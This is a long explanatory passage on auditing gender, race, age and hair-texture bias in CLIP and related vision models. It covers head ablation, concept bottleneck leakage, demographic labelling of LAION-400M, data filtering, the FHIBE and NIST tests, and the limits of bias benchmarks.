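Four heads passed the test for gender, all in the last three layers. Yasser and colleagues replaced each head's contribution with its average over all the photographs. This removes what the head adds directly to the image vector, but not any information it passes to later layers.

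They measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which compares the labels that men and women in the same occupation receive. For two genders and $N$ photographs it is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if gender made no difference. $V$ is 0 if men and women receive the same mix of labels and 1 if they never share a label. Averaged over the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, it fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Ten random sets of four heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 64.30% to 64.72%.

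So the effect is specific to these heads, but it is small, since 95% of the measured bias remained. It was much larger for doctors:

| Heads switched off | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| One head in the last layer | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

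One head produced most of the change, accounting for about 23 more correct labels among the 179 female doctors in the test. The same head produced most of the change for craftsmen, among whom CLIP often mislabelled women as sellers.

But switching off all four heads lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 points. Most of the nurses CLIP recognized were probably women, so the signal that made it mistake female doctors for nurses also helped it recognize real nurses. Of the 19 occupations, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend ablation for diagnosis, not repair.

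The replacement value may also have influenced the result. Because most people in FACET present as male, a head's average over all the photographs mostly reflects men. Ablation replaces the head's output for every woman with that average, which may be why the women's labels changed so much and the men's hardly did. An average that counts men and women equally would be a fairer replacement, and it might correct the labels of fewer female doctors.

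The method failed for age, as switching off three suspected heads lowered $V$ only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age gap was among guards, where CLIP classified 89.3% of young people and 44.8% of older people correctly. After the ablation, accuracy for older guards was still 44.8%, and $V$ for guards had risen slightly. CLIP may spread information about age over many heads, or phrases such as "Elder" may be a poor way to find the relevant heads. There were also only 29 older guards, too few to show a small improvement.

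### Circular thresholds

Both conditions for a suspect head depend on a threshold. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds, switched off the heads that passed each pair, and kept the pair that lowered $V$ the most without reducing accuracy. They reported $V$ on the same photographs they used to choose the thresholds. With so many attempts, some set of heads could lower $V$ by luck.

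They acknowledge the risk of circularity but argue that the search chose thresholds, not heads. This defence is weak because each pair of thresholds determines a set of heads. Their finding that random heads had no effect is better evidence, but it compares the best of up to 2,400 attempts with the average of ten. If the results for random sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 independent sets would lower $V$ by about 0.007. The actual drop was 0.019, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it, though the effects of heads may not follow a bell curve.

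Their remaining evidence is mixed. A separate method describes each head by the phrases that best explain how its output varies, and it connected the main head with "A photo of a woman". That result didn't depend on the search, but it shows only what the head encodes. They also cite the improved labels for doctors as independent support, but $V$ is calculated from those same labels. Choosing the thresholds on half the photographs and measuring $V$ on the other half would have avoided this.

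Yeo and colleagues came closer to such a test. They used generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations, choosing the attention heads on 25 occupations and testing on the other 152. To find heads to ablate, they took pictures that go against a stereotype and looked for heads that stood out more when CLIP was wrong than when it was right. In a model the same size as the one Yasser and colleagues audited, the average accuracy gap between men and women fell from 12.9 to 9.8 points. But Yeo and colleagues had also strengthened the heads that help recognize occupations, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the ablation.

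They also tested ablation alone on a different task, using the heads they had already chosen. They had CLIP search FairFace for descriptions such as "a photo of an evil person" and measured the gender balance of the top 1,000 results with Max Skew. Converted to percentages, the majority gender's share fell from roughly 68% to 59% in the smallest of three models, from 68% to 65% in the middle one, and from 57% to 56% in the largest. This supports the idea that a few heads carry gender bias from one task to another, but the effect varies a lot between models, and they did not ablate random heads for comparison.

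### Models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model seems to make these tests unnecessary. It first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and then calculates the label from those scores alone. Each concept has a visible weight, so an auditor can see which ones contribute to a label. If no concept on the list names gender, the model should have no way to use gender.

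In practice, information about gender leaks through the other concepts. Suppose each of 300 concept scores is higher for men by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the scores vary independently otherwise. None of them would look suspicious on its own. Added together, they separate the groups by

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 1.7$$

standard deviations, which is enough to guess a person's gender correctly about 81% of the time.

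Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, found leakage in a model that recognizes 200 activities. The model uses CLIP to score images on concepts that a language model proposed. Leakage here is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors. It was 8.19% for the concept model and 8.68% for an ordinary classifier on the same CLIP features, so the bottleneck barely reduced it.

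In one photograph of someone frying food, the concepts that contributed most to the model's label, "frying", were sensible ones such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But 332 concepts contributed in total, and when Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the label changed to "cooking". An auditor who read only the top of the list would have missed part of the reason for the original label.

They also trained the model to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. Some were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but "clay" and "a goal" were on the lists too. When they deleted the 46 concepts that a language model had rated most biased and retrained the final layer, the bias didn't decrease. They suspect that the new weights leaked gender through the remaining concepts. Setting the same concepts to zero in the original model, without retraining, lowered the bias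 measure by only 0.3 percentage points.

Keeping only the highest concept scores for each image worked better. Combined with training that penalizes the model when a second network can guess gender from its output, this lowered the measure to 6.29%. Accuracy was 42.69%, compared with 44.10% for the ordinary classifier. An auditor of such a model should therefore test whether its labels still reveal gender after each change, even if every concept on its list looks harmless.

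## Tracing the skew to the training images

An auditor who finds that a model uses gender to label doctors will want to know why. The cause may lie in the training images, their captions or the way the developers selected the images. To check, she needs to know who appears in the images, how the developers gathered and filtered them, who labelled them, and which attributes occur together.

### What datasheets leave out

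*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component, covering its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions to be answered include whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, "e.g., by age, gender", and how large each one is. They also include whether the data were observed directly, reported by the subjects or guessed by a model, so an auditor could tell whether a race label records identity or appearance.

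The datasheet questions about contents and collection don't mention hair or skin tone, so a team can answer all of them without describing either. The datasheet in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) covers age, perceived gender, country of origin and Fitzpatrick skin type, but not hair. Group sizes also don't show which attributes occur together, such as long hair and being a woman. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes another format, the Dataset Nutrition Label, that includes these joint distributions. A datasheet is also only the creators' account of a dataset, and Gebru and colleagues say it doesn't verify what the dataset contains.

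How training images are processed can matter as much as who appears in them. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image–text pairs from the web, with a download script that blurs every face its detector finds. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) estimates that the detector misses faces in 100 to 119 million of the samples, and that the missed faces are smaller and darker on average than the blurred ones. A model trained on the default download would be trained mostly on blurred faces, and the unblurred ones would tend to be small and dim. If the model represented skin tone badly, an auditor who knew only the demographic counts might blame the mix of people in the images instead of the blurring.

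### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M came without demographic labels. In October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues published software-generated labels for the whole dataset. LAION distributes web addresses rather than images, and by September 2022 the team could still download about 91% of the images.

A detection program drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. One annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were labeled correctly, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person the program missed. Girrbach and colleagues then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and people don't reliably agree about gender in boxes that small. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

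To label gender, they had three VLMs sort 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They chose 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a classifier. For race and ethnicity, they searched the captions for countries and other terms linked to seven groups, and again kept only the boxes on which the VLMs agreed. The two classifiers then labelled the rest of the dataset.

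The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes and the race classifier 87.4%. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, since boxes that three models agree on are easier than average. On FACET, where people assigned the labels, the gender classifier was 90% accurate, although Girrbach and colleagues suspect that about a tenth of FACET's gender labels are wrong.

Two people also labelled 648 of the images. For race, their agreement with the classifier averaged 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.654. So the classifier does about as well as a third person would, but a single label is unreliable. Totals over millions of boxes are more useful, provided the errors aren't biased in one direction.

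### Who appears with which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. More than half have no clear race label. White people account for about 28% of the boxes and Black people for about 7%. That 7% is still some 14 million boxes, about eleven times the number of training images in ImageNet.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the original captions for 63 words related to crime. They compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset:

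| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of Middle Eastern people roughly triples. The word list includes "acquittal", "warrant" and "battery", so some of these captions may be about lawyers, victims or phones. But CLIP learns from whatever text accompanies an image, so it could learn to associate a group with crime even from captions that don't describe anyone as a criminal.

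In a separate analysis, Girrbach and colleagues had a VLM describe each person, then used sparse autoencoders to find the topics most strongly linked to each group. White people were linked to general topics such as ageing and pregnancy, and other groups more often to regional religions, sports and traditions. The researchers take this to confirm that White people are the default in the dataset. This is weaker evidence than the crime words, because the default could come from the VLM's descriptions rather than the images. The researchers had also found the training images for their race classifier partly by searching for country names, which would favour people in recognizably regional settings.

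None of the labels covers hair, but the descriptions are public and often mention it, with phrases such as "dark, curly hair". An auditor could search them for braids or coily hair to get a rough count for each group. The auditor would have to allow for the VLM mentioning texture more often when it is unusual.

### How far the data predict gender bias

Girrbach and colleagues also report that the data predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They started with words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", keeping those that appear in at least 100 captions. For each word, they took the captions whose images show only women or only men and calculated the share with women. They then measured the word's gender lean in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. For a word $c$, let $\mu_F(c)$ and $\mu_M(c)$ be its average cosine similarity to a set of images of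 women and a set of images of men, and let $\sigma(c)$ be the standard deviation of its similarities to all these images. The lean is

$$d_c = \frac{\mu_F(c) - \mu_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}.$$

A positive value means the word is closer to images of women. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated up to 100 usable pictures per word and counted the women.

The last step was to fit a straight line that predicts each word's lean from its share of women in the data. The quality of the fit is

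$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (d_c - \hat{d}_c)^2}{\sum_c (d_c - \bar{d})^2},$$

where $\hat{d}_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{d}$ is the average lean. For CLIP, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs represented men and women. For two versions of Stable Diffusion it was 0.64 and 0.63. Curved lines added only one to three percentage points.

$R^2$ measures how well the data predict the differences between words, not how much bias the data cause. Suppose three words appear with women in 20%, 50% and 80% of their training images, and a generator draws women for them 5%, 20% and 35% of the time. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1. Yet the generator draws men 80% of the time for the word whose training images are evenly split, and that even split can't account for the skew.

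The real models show a similar tilt. CLIP tends to associate words that occur about equally with men and women more with men, and Stable Diffusion still generates mostly men for many words that occur mostly with women. We therefore can't conclude that balancing these counts would remove 60 to 70% of the bias. Testing this would require changing the counts and retraining the models, which Girrbach and colleagues did not do.

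The labelling may also have inflated the fit a little. The gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If it labels a mostly hidden person in a hard hat "male", it raises the male count for "builder", and CLIP may link builders to men for the same reason. The male counts and CLIP would then agree partly because both reflect the same stereotype. But the classifier never confused men with women in the human check, so this effect is probably small.

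The 60 to 70% figure also applies only to gender, so an auditor shouldn't quote it in a report about skin tone or hair. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't White. Even for gender, the line fitted poorly when Girrbach and colleagues looked only at crime words.

### Describing a dataset with learned features

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for skew in datasets and needs no labels beyond the class labels. Choi and Lim trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, kept 3,103 of its 32,768 features and had GPT-4o name them. For each class, ConceptScope then sorts the features into three types. Target concepts, such as a turtle's shell, are needed to recognize the class. Context concepts only appear alongside it, and those that appear unusually strongly are called bias concepts.

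To separate targets from context, ConceptScope hides the part of the image where a feature is active, then shows only that part, and measures how similar CLIP finds each version to the class name. For one picture of a freight car, the similarity was 0.25 for the whole image, 0.20 with the train hidden and 0.27 with only the train visible. The score averages two ratios,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.25}{0.20} + \frac{0.27}{0.25}\right) \approx 1.17,$$

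which is high enough to make the train a target. Railway tracks and graffiti scored lower and became context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

On six labelled datasets, the best feature for each attribute reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better of two caption-based methods. The score for CelebA was 0.81, but the attributes tested there were mostly hair colours, simple hairstyles and accessories, and did not include coily hair or skin tone. ConceptScope also found the known biases in Waterbirds and CelebA every time, as did two older methods. On a harder test, its precision was 73% to 74%, compared with 55% to 67% for the older methods.

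In ImageNet, the audit linked the class "bridegroom" to East Asian cultural contexts. Many of the bridegrooms in the images may be East Asian, but the link could also come from CLIP, which the autoencoder was built on. CLIP seems to represent East Asian people more distinctly than White people, so it could have a clear feature for an East Asian wedding and none for a White one. In that case, only the East Asian association could appear as a bias. Counting the East Asian and White bridegrooms in the training images would show whether the images themselves are skewed.

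A related weakness is that the threshold compares concepts within one class, so a concept that is equally common in every class could still count as a bias of each. ImageNet and the other datasets Choi and Lim explored average 2.45 bias concepts per class, which an auditor should treat as leads. The absence of a lead is even harder to interpret, because ConceptScope may be unable to report that a dataset lacks coily hair if CLIP represents it poorly.

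### Comparing 131 CLIP models

If the training data cause the skew, it should vary more with the data than with the model's architecture. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested this on 131 CLIP models with 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. They measured whether each model places one group closer than another to pleasant words or images, using a standardized difference like the one above. They used regression to estimate how each feature of the models related to this difference.

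The choice of dataset mattered most. Compared with models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs, effect sizes were 0.33 higher for the LAION family, 0.40 higher for CommonPool and 0.61 higher for DFN, whose creators used a neural network to select the data. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect.

This is good evidence that data selection matters, but "bias" here includes some harmless associations. Some of the tests measure whether a model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, or more with musical instruments than with weapons. Better models scored higher on those tests, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82. DFN's selection improves performance, so part of its high coefficient may reflect only these harmless associations. Separate regressions for the race and gender tests would show how much.

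Dataset size is also hard to separate from the choice of dataset. CC12M is the smallest of the 26, and YFCC15M, which is also small, showed little increase over it. Girrbach and colleagues cite a study that kept the source the same and found that moving from LAION-400M to the two-billion-pair version doubled gender skew.

CC12M's low scores are hard to explain by the mix of people in its images. Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on the dataset and found a mix much like LAION-400M's, with slightly more White people. However, CC12M's creators replaced names in the captions with the word "person", and Ghate and colleagues suspect that this removed some information about social groups. They haven't tested this, but it fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's default depends a lot on how people write captions.

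### Who the filter removes

Developers often filter web data with an existing CLIP model, keeping only pairs whose image and text are similar enough. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million CommonPool pairs and kept the top 30%. The researchers then ran Amazon's face analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images, about 11,000 of which contained exactly one face.

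Before filtering, images that the software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1%. Afterwards the surplus was 63.9%, although the share of images that passed was only 3.8 percentage points higher for men. A small difference can do this because the pass rates are low. If 25% of the women's images and 28.8% of the men's pass, the ratio of men to women grows from 1.42 to

$$1.42 \times \frac{28.8}{25} \approx 1.64.$$

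A second labelling method found a similar gap, with pass rates of 25% and 28%.

The results for race follow a different pattern. The filter removed faces labelled Asian at the highest rate, followed by those labelled White, Latino and Black. It therefore favoured faces labelled Black, even though about two thirds of the sample was labelled White. Language may partly explain why faces labelled Asian passed least often, since 48% of English captions passed and captions in other languages passed much less often.

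The race labels came from CLIP's own representation of faces, so they reflect how CLIP groups people more than who those people are. Hong and colleagues point out that some groups' images may come from websites with better captions. The study doesn't show that CLIP rejects a photograph because of the person in it. But the effect on the training set is the same whatever the cause, and an auditor won't find it in a datasheet that describes only the unfiltered pool.

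### Does rarity make a concept narrow?

The rarity of coily hair in the training images may not explain why a model's concept of hair is narrow. A model may need only a few thousand examples to learn a texture, and a large web dataset could include far more than that even if the texture is rare. A model can also fail to learn a common texture if recognizing it does not help with the training task.

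Experiments with balanced data test the explanation more directly. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained over 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image–text pairs. For some, they equalized the numbers of men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. They measured two kinds of bias. One was the model's default, or how much more probable it found "man" than "woman" on 8,000 ImageNet pictures. The other was its associations, averaged over all occupations $Y$:

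$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\big|\,p(y \mid \text{man}) - p(y \mid \text{woman})\,\big|.$$

Balancing reduced both but did not eliminate them, possibly because the model can still associate gender with an occupation through other concepts. For example, half the pilots in the data might be women, but cockpits look like machines, and machines may appear mostly with men in other images. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore also removed the correlation between gender and a list of such concepts, including computers and briefcases. This helped with the default but made the occupational associations worse, probably because the balancing procedure couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once.

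The default also depended heavily on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training, while the associations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. If a developer later fine-tuned the model on other data, an auditor who traces a default back to the main training set could therefore identify the wrong source.

Results for simpler models are more encouraging. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares gender classifiers trained on UTKFace, FairFace and a new dataset balanced across combinations of groups, and concludes that balancing can reduce bias more than many changes to the model itself. The two findings are compatible because a gender classifier has one task and a fixed set of labels, whereas CLIP learns from captions on all kinds of subjects and can still pick up bias in many other ways after a few attributes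 are balanced.

Balanced counts can also be misleading. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) replaces ethnic categories with continuous labels, which reveal imbalance that category counts can hide. A set with equal numbers of images labeled "curly" and "straight" might likewise contain almost no tight coils.

To test whether a hair concept is narrow because coily hair is rare in the training images, an auditor could train several small encoders on image sets of the same size, with coily hair in 1%, 5% or 25% of the images. The captions, skin tones and photographic style should be as similar as possible across the sets. If the concept's sensitivity to coily hair rises with its share of the images, rarity is at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, the auditor should examine the captions next.

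### When the training data are secret

OpenAI used 500,000 search queries to gather CLIP's training pairs, which it has not released. Other researchers have reconstructed the queries and built a similar dataset. An auditor can use that dataset or LAION-400M as a stand-in, but neither is a copy of the original, and LAION's creators filtered theirs with OpenAI's CLIP. A study that Girrbach and colleagues cite compared models of the same size and found more gender bias with LAION-400M and more racial bias with OpenAI's data, so an auditor who relies on a stand-in could misidentify the cause of a skew.

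A safer approach is to run the same inspection on an open model with the same architecture. If a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M has the same narrow hair concept, the auditor can look for the cause in data she can see, then treat that cause as a hypothesis about the closed model. If the open model lacks the concept, the architecture alone is unlikely to be responsible.

Disclosure laws offer limited help. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for it covers the types of data, their approximate size and the main sources. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires a similar summary for generative AI. Neither law requires counts by skin tone or hair texture. They also mainly apply to models that generate content, so the developer of a face classifier or an encoder like CLIP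 may not have to publish anything.

A developer who won't share the images might still agree to run the auditor's labelling script and return the totals. The most useful totals would cover the data before and after filtering, any fine-tuning data, and how often captions mention hair texture for each group. The auditor should also ask for a small random sample labelled by hand, because otherwise she can't tell whether the script recognizes coily hair any better than the model does.

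## Comparing the inspection with behavioural benchmarks

A system harms people through its outputs. As of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involved a mistaken face-recognition match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect wasn't pregnant. People could see the match was wrong without knowing which features the network had compared.

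Behavioural benchmarks count a model's errors by demographic group. They require no theory of how the model works internally and no access to its activations, so an outsider can run them on a commercial system. An auditor who finds that a model's hair concept is skewed, but finds no effect on any output, has not yet shown that the skew matters to anyone. It therefore makes sense to test behaviour first, then check whether inspection can explain or predict the results.

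### Gender Shades and the early tests of CLIP

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial gender classifiers in Gender Shades. The classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. A follow-up study found that the vendors had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. A behavioural result can therefore prompt a repair even when outsiders don't know what caused the errors.

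Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, ran some of the first output tests of CLIP. They had it sort 10,000 FairFace photographs into 14 combinations of race and gender, but added three labels related to crime, such as "thief", and four for animals, including "gorilla". CLIP chose the added labels at these rates:

| Perceived race | Crime labels | Animal labels |
|---|---|---|
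| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The animal column is relevant to the CLIP unit that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. In the output test, a CLIP model mislabelled Black people as animals more often than other people. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the output test used a vision transformer, while OpenAI's study of units dealt mainly with a convolutional version of CLIP.

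The crime column is harder to interpret. White faces have the highest rate, perhaps because CLIP's "White" label fits them poorly, so any added label can easily score higher.

The choice of labels also affected the results for age. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list, the share of 10- to 19-year-olds who received a crime or animal label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, the share hardly changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Both runs used the same weights, so inspecting the image encoder could not have predicted the difference without the list of labels.

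### FHIBE and hairstyle

Most face benchmarks use photographs that researchers took from the web without asking anyone. In November 2025, Sony AI published an alternative in *Nature*, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, all of whom signed a consent form and earned at least their local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time. When someone does, Sony releases a version without their photographs and tells every user to delete the old one, though this can't undo what others have already published or built. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more.

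Because the participants took part knowingly, Sony could ask them for their ancestry, pronouns, natural skin tone and natural hair type, as well as the skin tone, hair type and hairstyle visible in each photograph. Their answers let an auditor distinguish someone with naturally straight hair from someone who has straightened coily hair, which FACET's labels don't allow. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, the project's leader, explains that the team asked for pronouns because gender identity and sex can be more sensitive to disclose.

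Hairstyle mattered in several tests. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that greater variation in hairstyle was a factor. *FHIBE*, the team's own account on Springer Nature Communities, adds that CLIP misgendered people based on hairstyle and presentation. In Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, Xiang says VLMs often associated long hair with "she/her" and short hair with "he/him".

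The SAE feature that combined "female" with a hairstyle could have come from the SAE's own training images. The FHIBE results are evidence of the same association in CLIP's outputs, with no SAE involved. They don't completely isolate the effect of hair, since people with a particular hairstyle may also tend to wear particular clothes or makeup. Editing only the hair in the images would be a stricter test. However, the datasheet lists image editing among the intended uses but forbids derivative works of the images, so an auditor should ask Sony first.

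An accuracy gap can also come from the test photographs. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Bhatta (2023) found that the gap between women and men largely disappears when the test images are balanced on how hairstyle affects appearance. An auditor who saw only the original gap might have searched the network for a poor concept of women's faces.

FHIBE underrepresents light skin tones and older people. Participants had to know some English, and the project excluded children and residents of mainland China and four US states. It also rejected filtered and excessively blurry photographs, so results may not carry over to security footage. The dataset's terms allow training only for methods that detect or reduce bias, and they forbid predicting a participant's gender or race. They probably allow fitting a hair direction on FHIBE but may forbid fitting a gender direction.

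### Official tests of face recognition

FHIBE's terms also prohibit using it to test law enforcement tools, so official tests are the main evidence about those tools. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports results by age, sex and region of birth in tables dated March 2025. A false non-match is a failure to connect two photographs of the same person, while a false match connects photographs of two different people.

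NIST measures false matches on pairs of high-quality portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to produce 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then compares the rates for 50 groups. False non-matches depend heavily on image quality, and underexposing dark-skinned people or pointing the camera at the wrong angle for very tall people can raise the rate. False matches vary between groups even when the images are good, because the algorithm's similarity scores are higher for some groups, possibly because it was trained on too few images of them. Inspecting the network is therefore more likely to explain a gap in false matches, while a gap in false non-matches may require better lighting.

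Searching a database makes false matches more likely. If each comparison has a false-match probability $f$ and a search makes $N$ independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N.$$

With a million photographs, the chance is about 1% if $f$ is one in 100 million, and about 10% if $f$ is one in 10 million. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't work this way, so evaluators need to test searches directly.

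UK police compare images of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the search tool wrongly returned a match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports rates of 0.04% for White subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. If the 5.5% combines both sexes, women accounted for about 97% of the false positives among Black subjects, which an audit by race alone would not have shown.

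These rates come from running the tool at a lower setting, presumably a lower match threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An auditor who studied only the network's concepts could not have known which version the police would choose.

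The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that the UK data regulator had not heard about the bias earlier. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. That finding is more reassuring if the test was large. With 500 searches per group, true rates of 0.05% and 0.5% would produce an average of 0.25 and 2.5 false positives, so the test could easily miss a tenfold gap.

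### Image generators given neutral prompts

A generator has no correct answer to "a person", so a test can only describe what it tends to draw. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri had two commercial generators make 400 pictures for each of four prompts, using the versions available in January 2026. Face-analysis software classed this share of the people as men:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
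|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The software classed about 96% of the people from each generator as White, whatever the prompt. So the racial default held across models and wordings, while the gender default did not. Earlier tests of markedness in CLIP showed the same contrast, which makes it more plausible that the racial default is common among models trained on web data.

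The race labels depend on the software's accuracy, though. The people in Gemini's images had darker skin on average than those in GPT's, at roughly 4 to 5 on the Monk scale versus about 3.5, yet the software labelled almost the same share of both as White. Balestri suggests that blush on the women's faces may have affected the skin measurements.

In an older test of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) measured the default without race labels. Their paper, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used CLIP to compare pictures of "a person" with pictures from more specific prompts. The average similarity was 0.71 for people from Europe and 0.68 for North America, but only 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia. It was 0.64 for men and 0.59 for women, so the gender default was again much weaker. CLIP's own skew could affect these numbers, but human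 ratings of similarity agreed closely with them.

### How fragile a benchmark score can be

Behavioural tests need controls as much as internal tests do. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota (2025) made small changes to photographs from four benchmarks, including FACET. Masking 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background shifted bias scores by up to 43% for versions of CLIP and up to 175% for VLMs that generate text. A benchmark's bias score can therefore partly reflect what surrounds the women and men in its photographs.

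*Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) asked five VLMs whether people in 5,010 photographs had each of 100 traits, such as "loyal" or "vulgar", and phrased every question in five ways. The wording significantly affected how likely the models were to answer "yes". All five models were more likely than average to say "yes" to most of the negative traits for men, and to at least 88% of them for people labelled Middle Eastern.

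Their overall bias score is less informative. It counts the traits for which at least one of the five wordings gives a statistically significant difference between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. The five models scored between 98 and 100 out of 100. But with thousands of photographs, even a tiny difference can be significant. And if the five tests were independent, a model with no bias would still get a positive result for

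$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

of the traits. The true floor is probably lower, because answers to similar questions are correlated, but it isn't zero. An auditor who wants to compare behaviour with an internal measure needs the size of each difference, since a score on which every model is close to 100 leaves almost nothing to predict.

### Do internal measures predict outputs?

If internal measures predicted behaviour well, an auditor could replace many output tests with one inspection. The most favourable evidence comes from *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025), which studied two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another model that relates images and text, on search tasks without further training.

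In one experiment, the researchers used 1,000 face images from each of six groups, made from Chicago Face Database portraits and blends of them. For the internal measure, they calculated how much closer each image was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones, using the same kind of standardized difference as Girrbach and colleagues' measure of gender lean. For the behavioural measure, the model retrieved the 500 words closest to each image from a list of about 20,000, and the researchers averaged how pleasant people had rated those words. They ranked the images on each measure and correlated the rankings. Across 114 such analyses, the average correlation was 0.83.

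A high correlation is partly built in, because both measures start from the similarities between the same image vector and the vectors of words. Suppose the similarity between image $i$ and word $t$ is

$$\cos(i,t) = c_i + \beta_i V_t + \text{noise},$$

where $V_t$ is how pleasant the word is. An image with a high $\beta_i$ will be closer to the positive words, and it will also retrieve more pleasant words. The two measures would then agree even though neither had predicted anything independent of the other.

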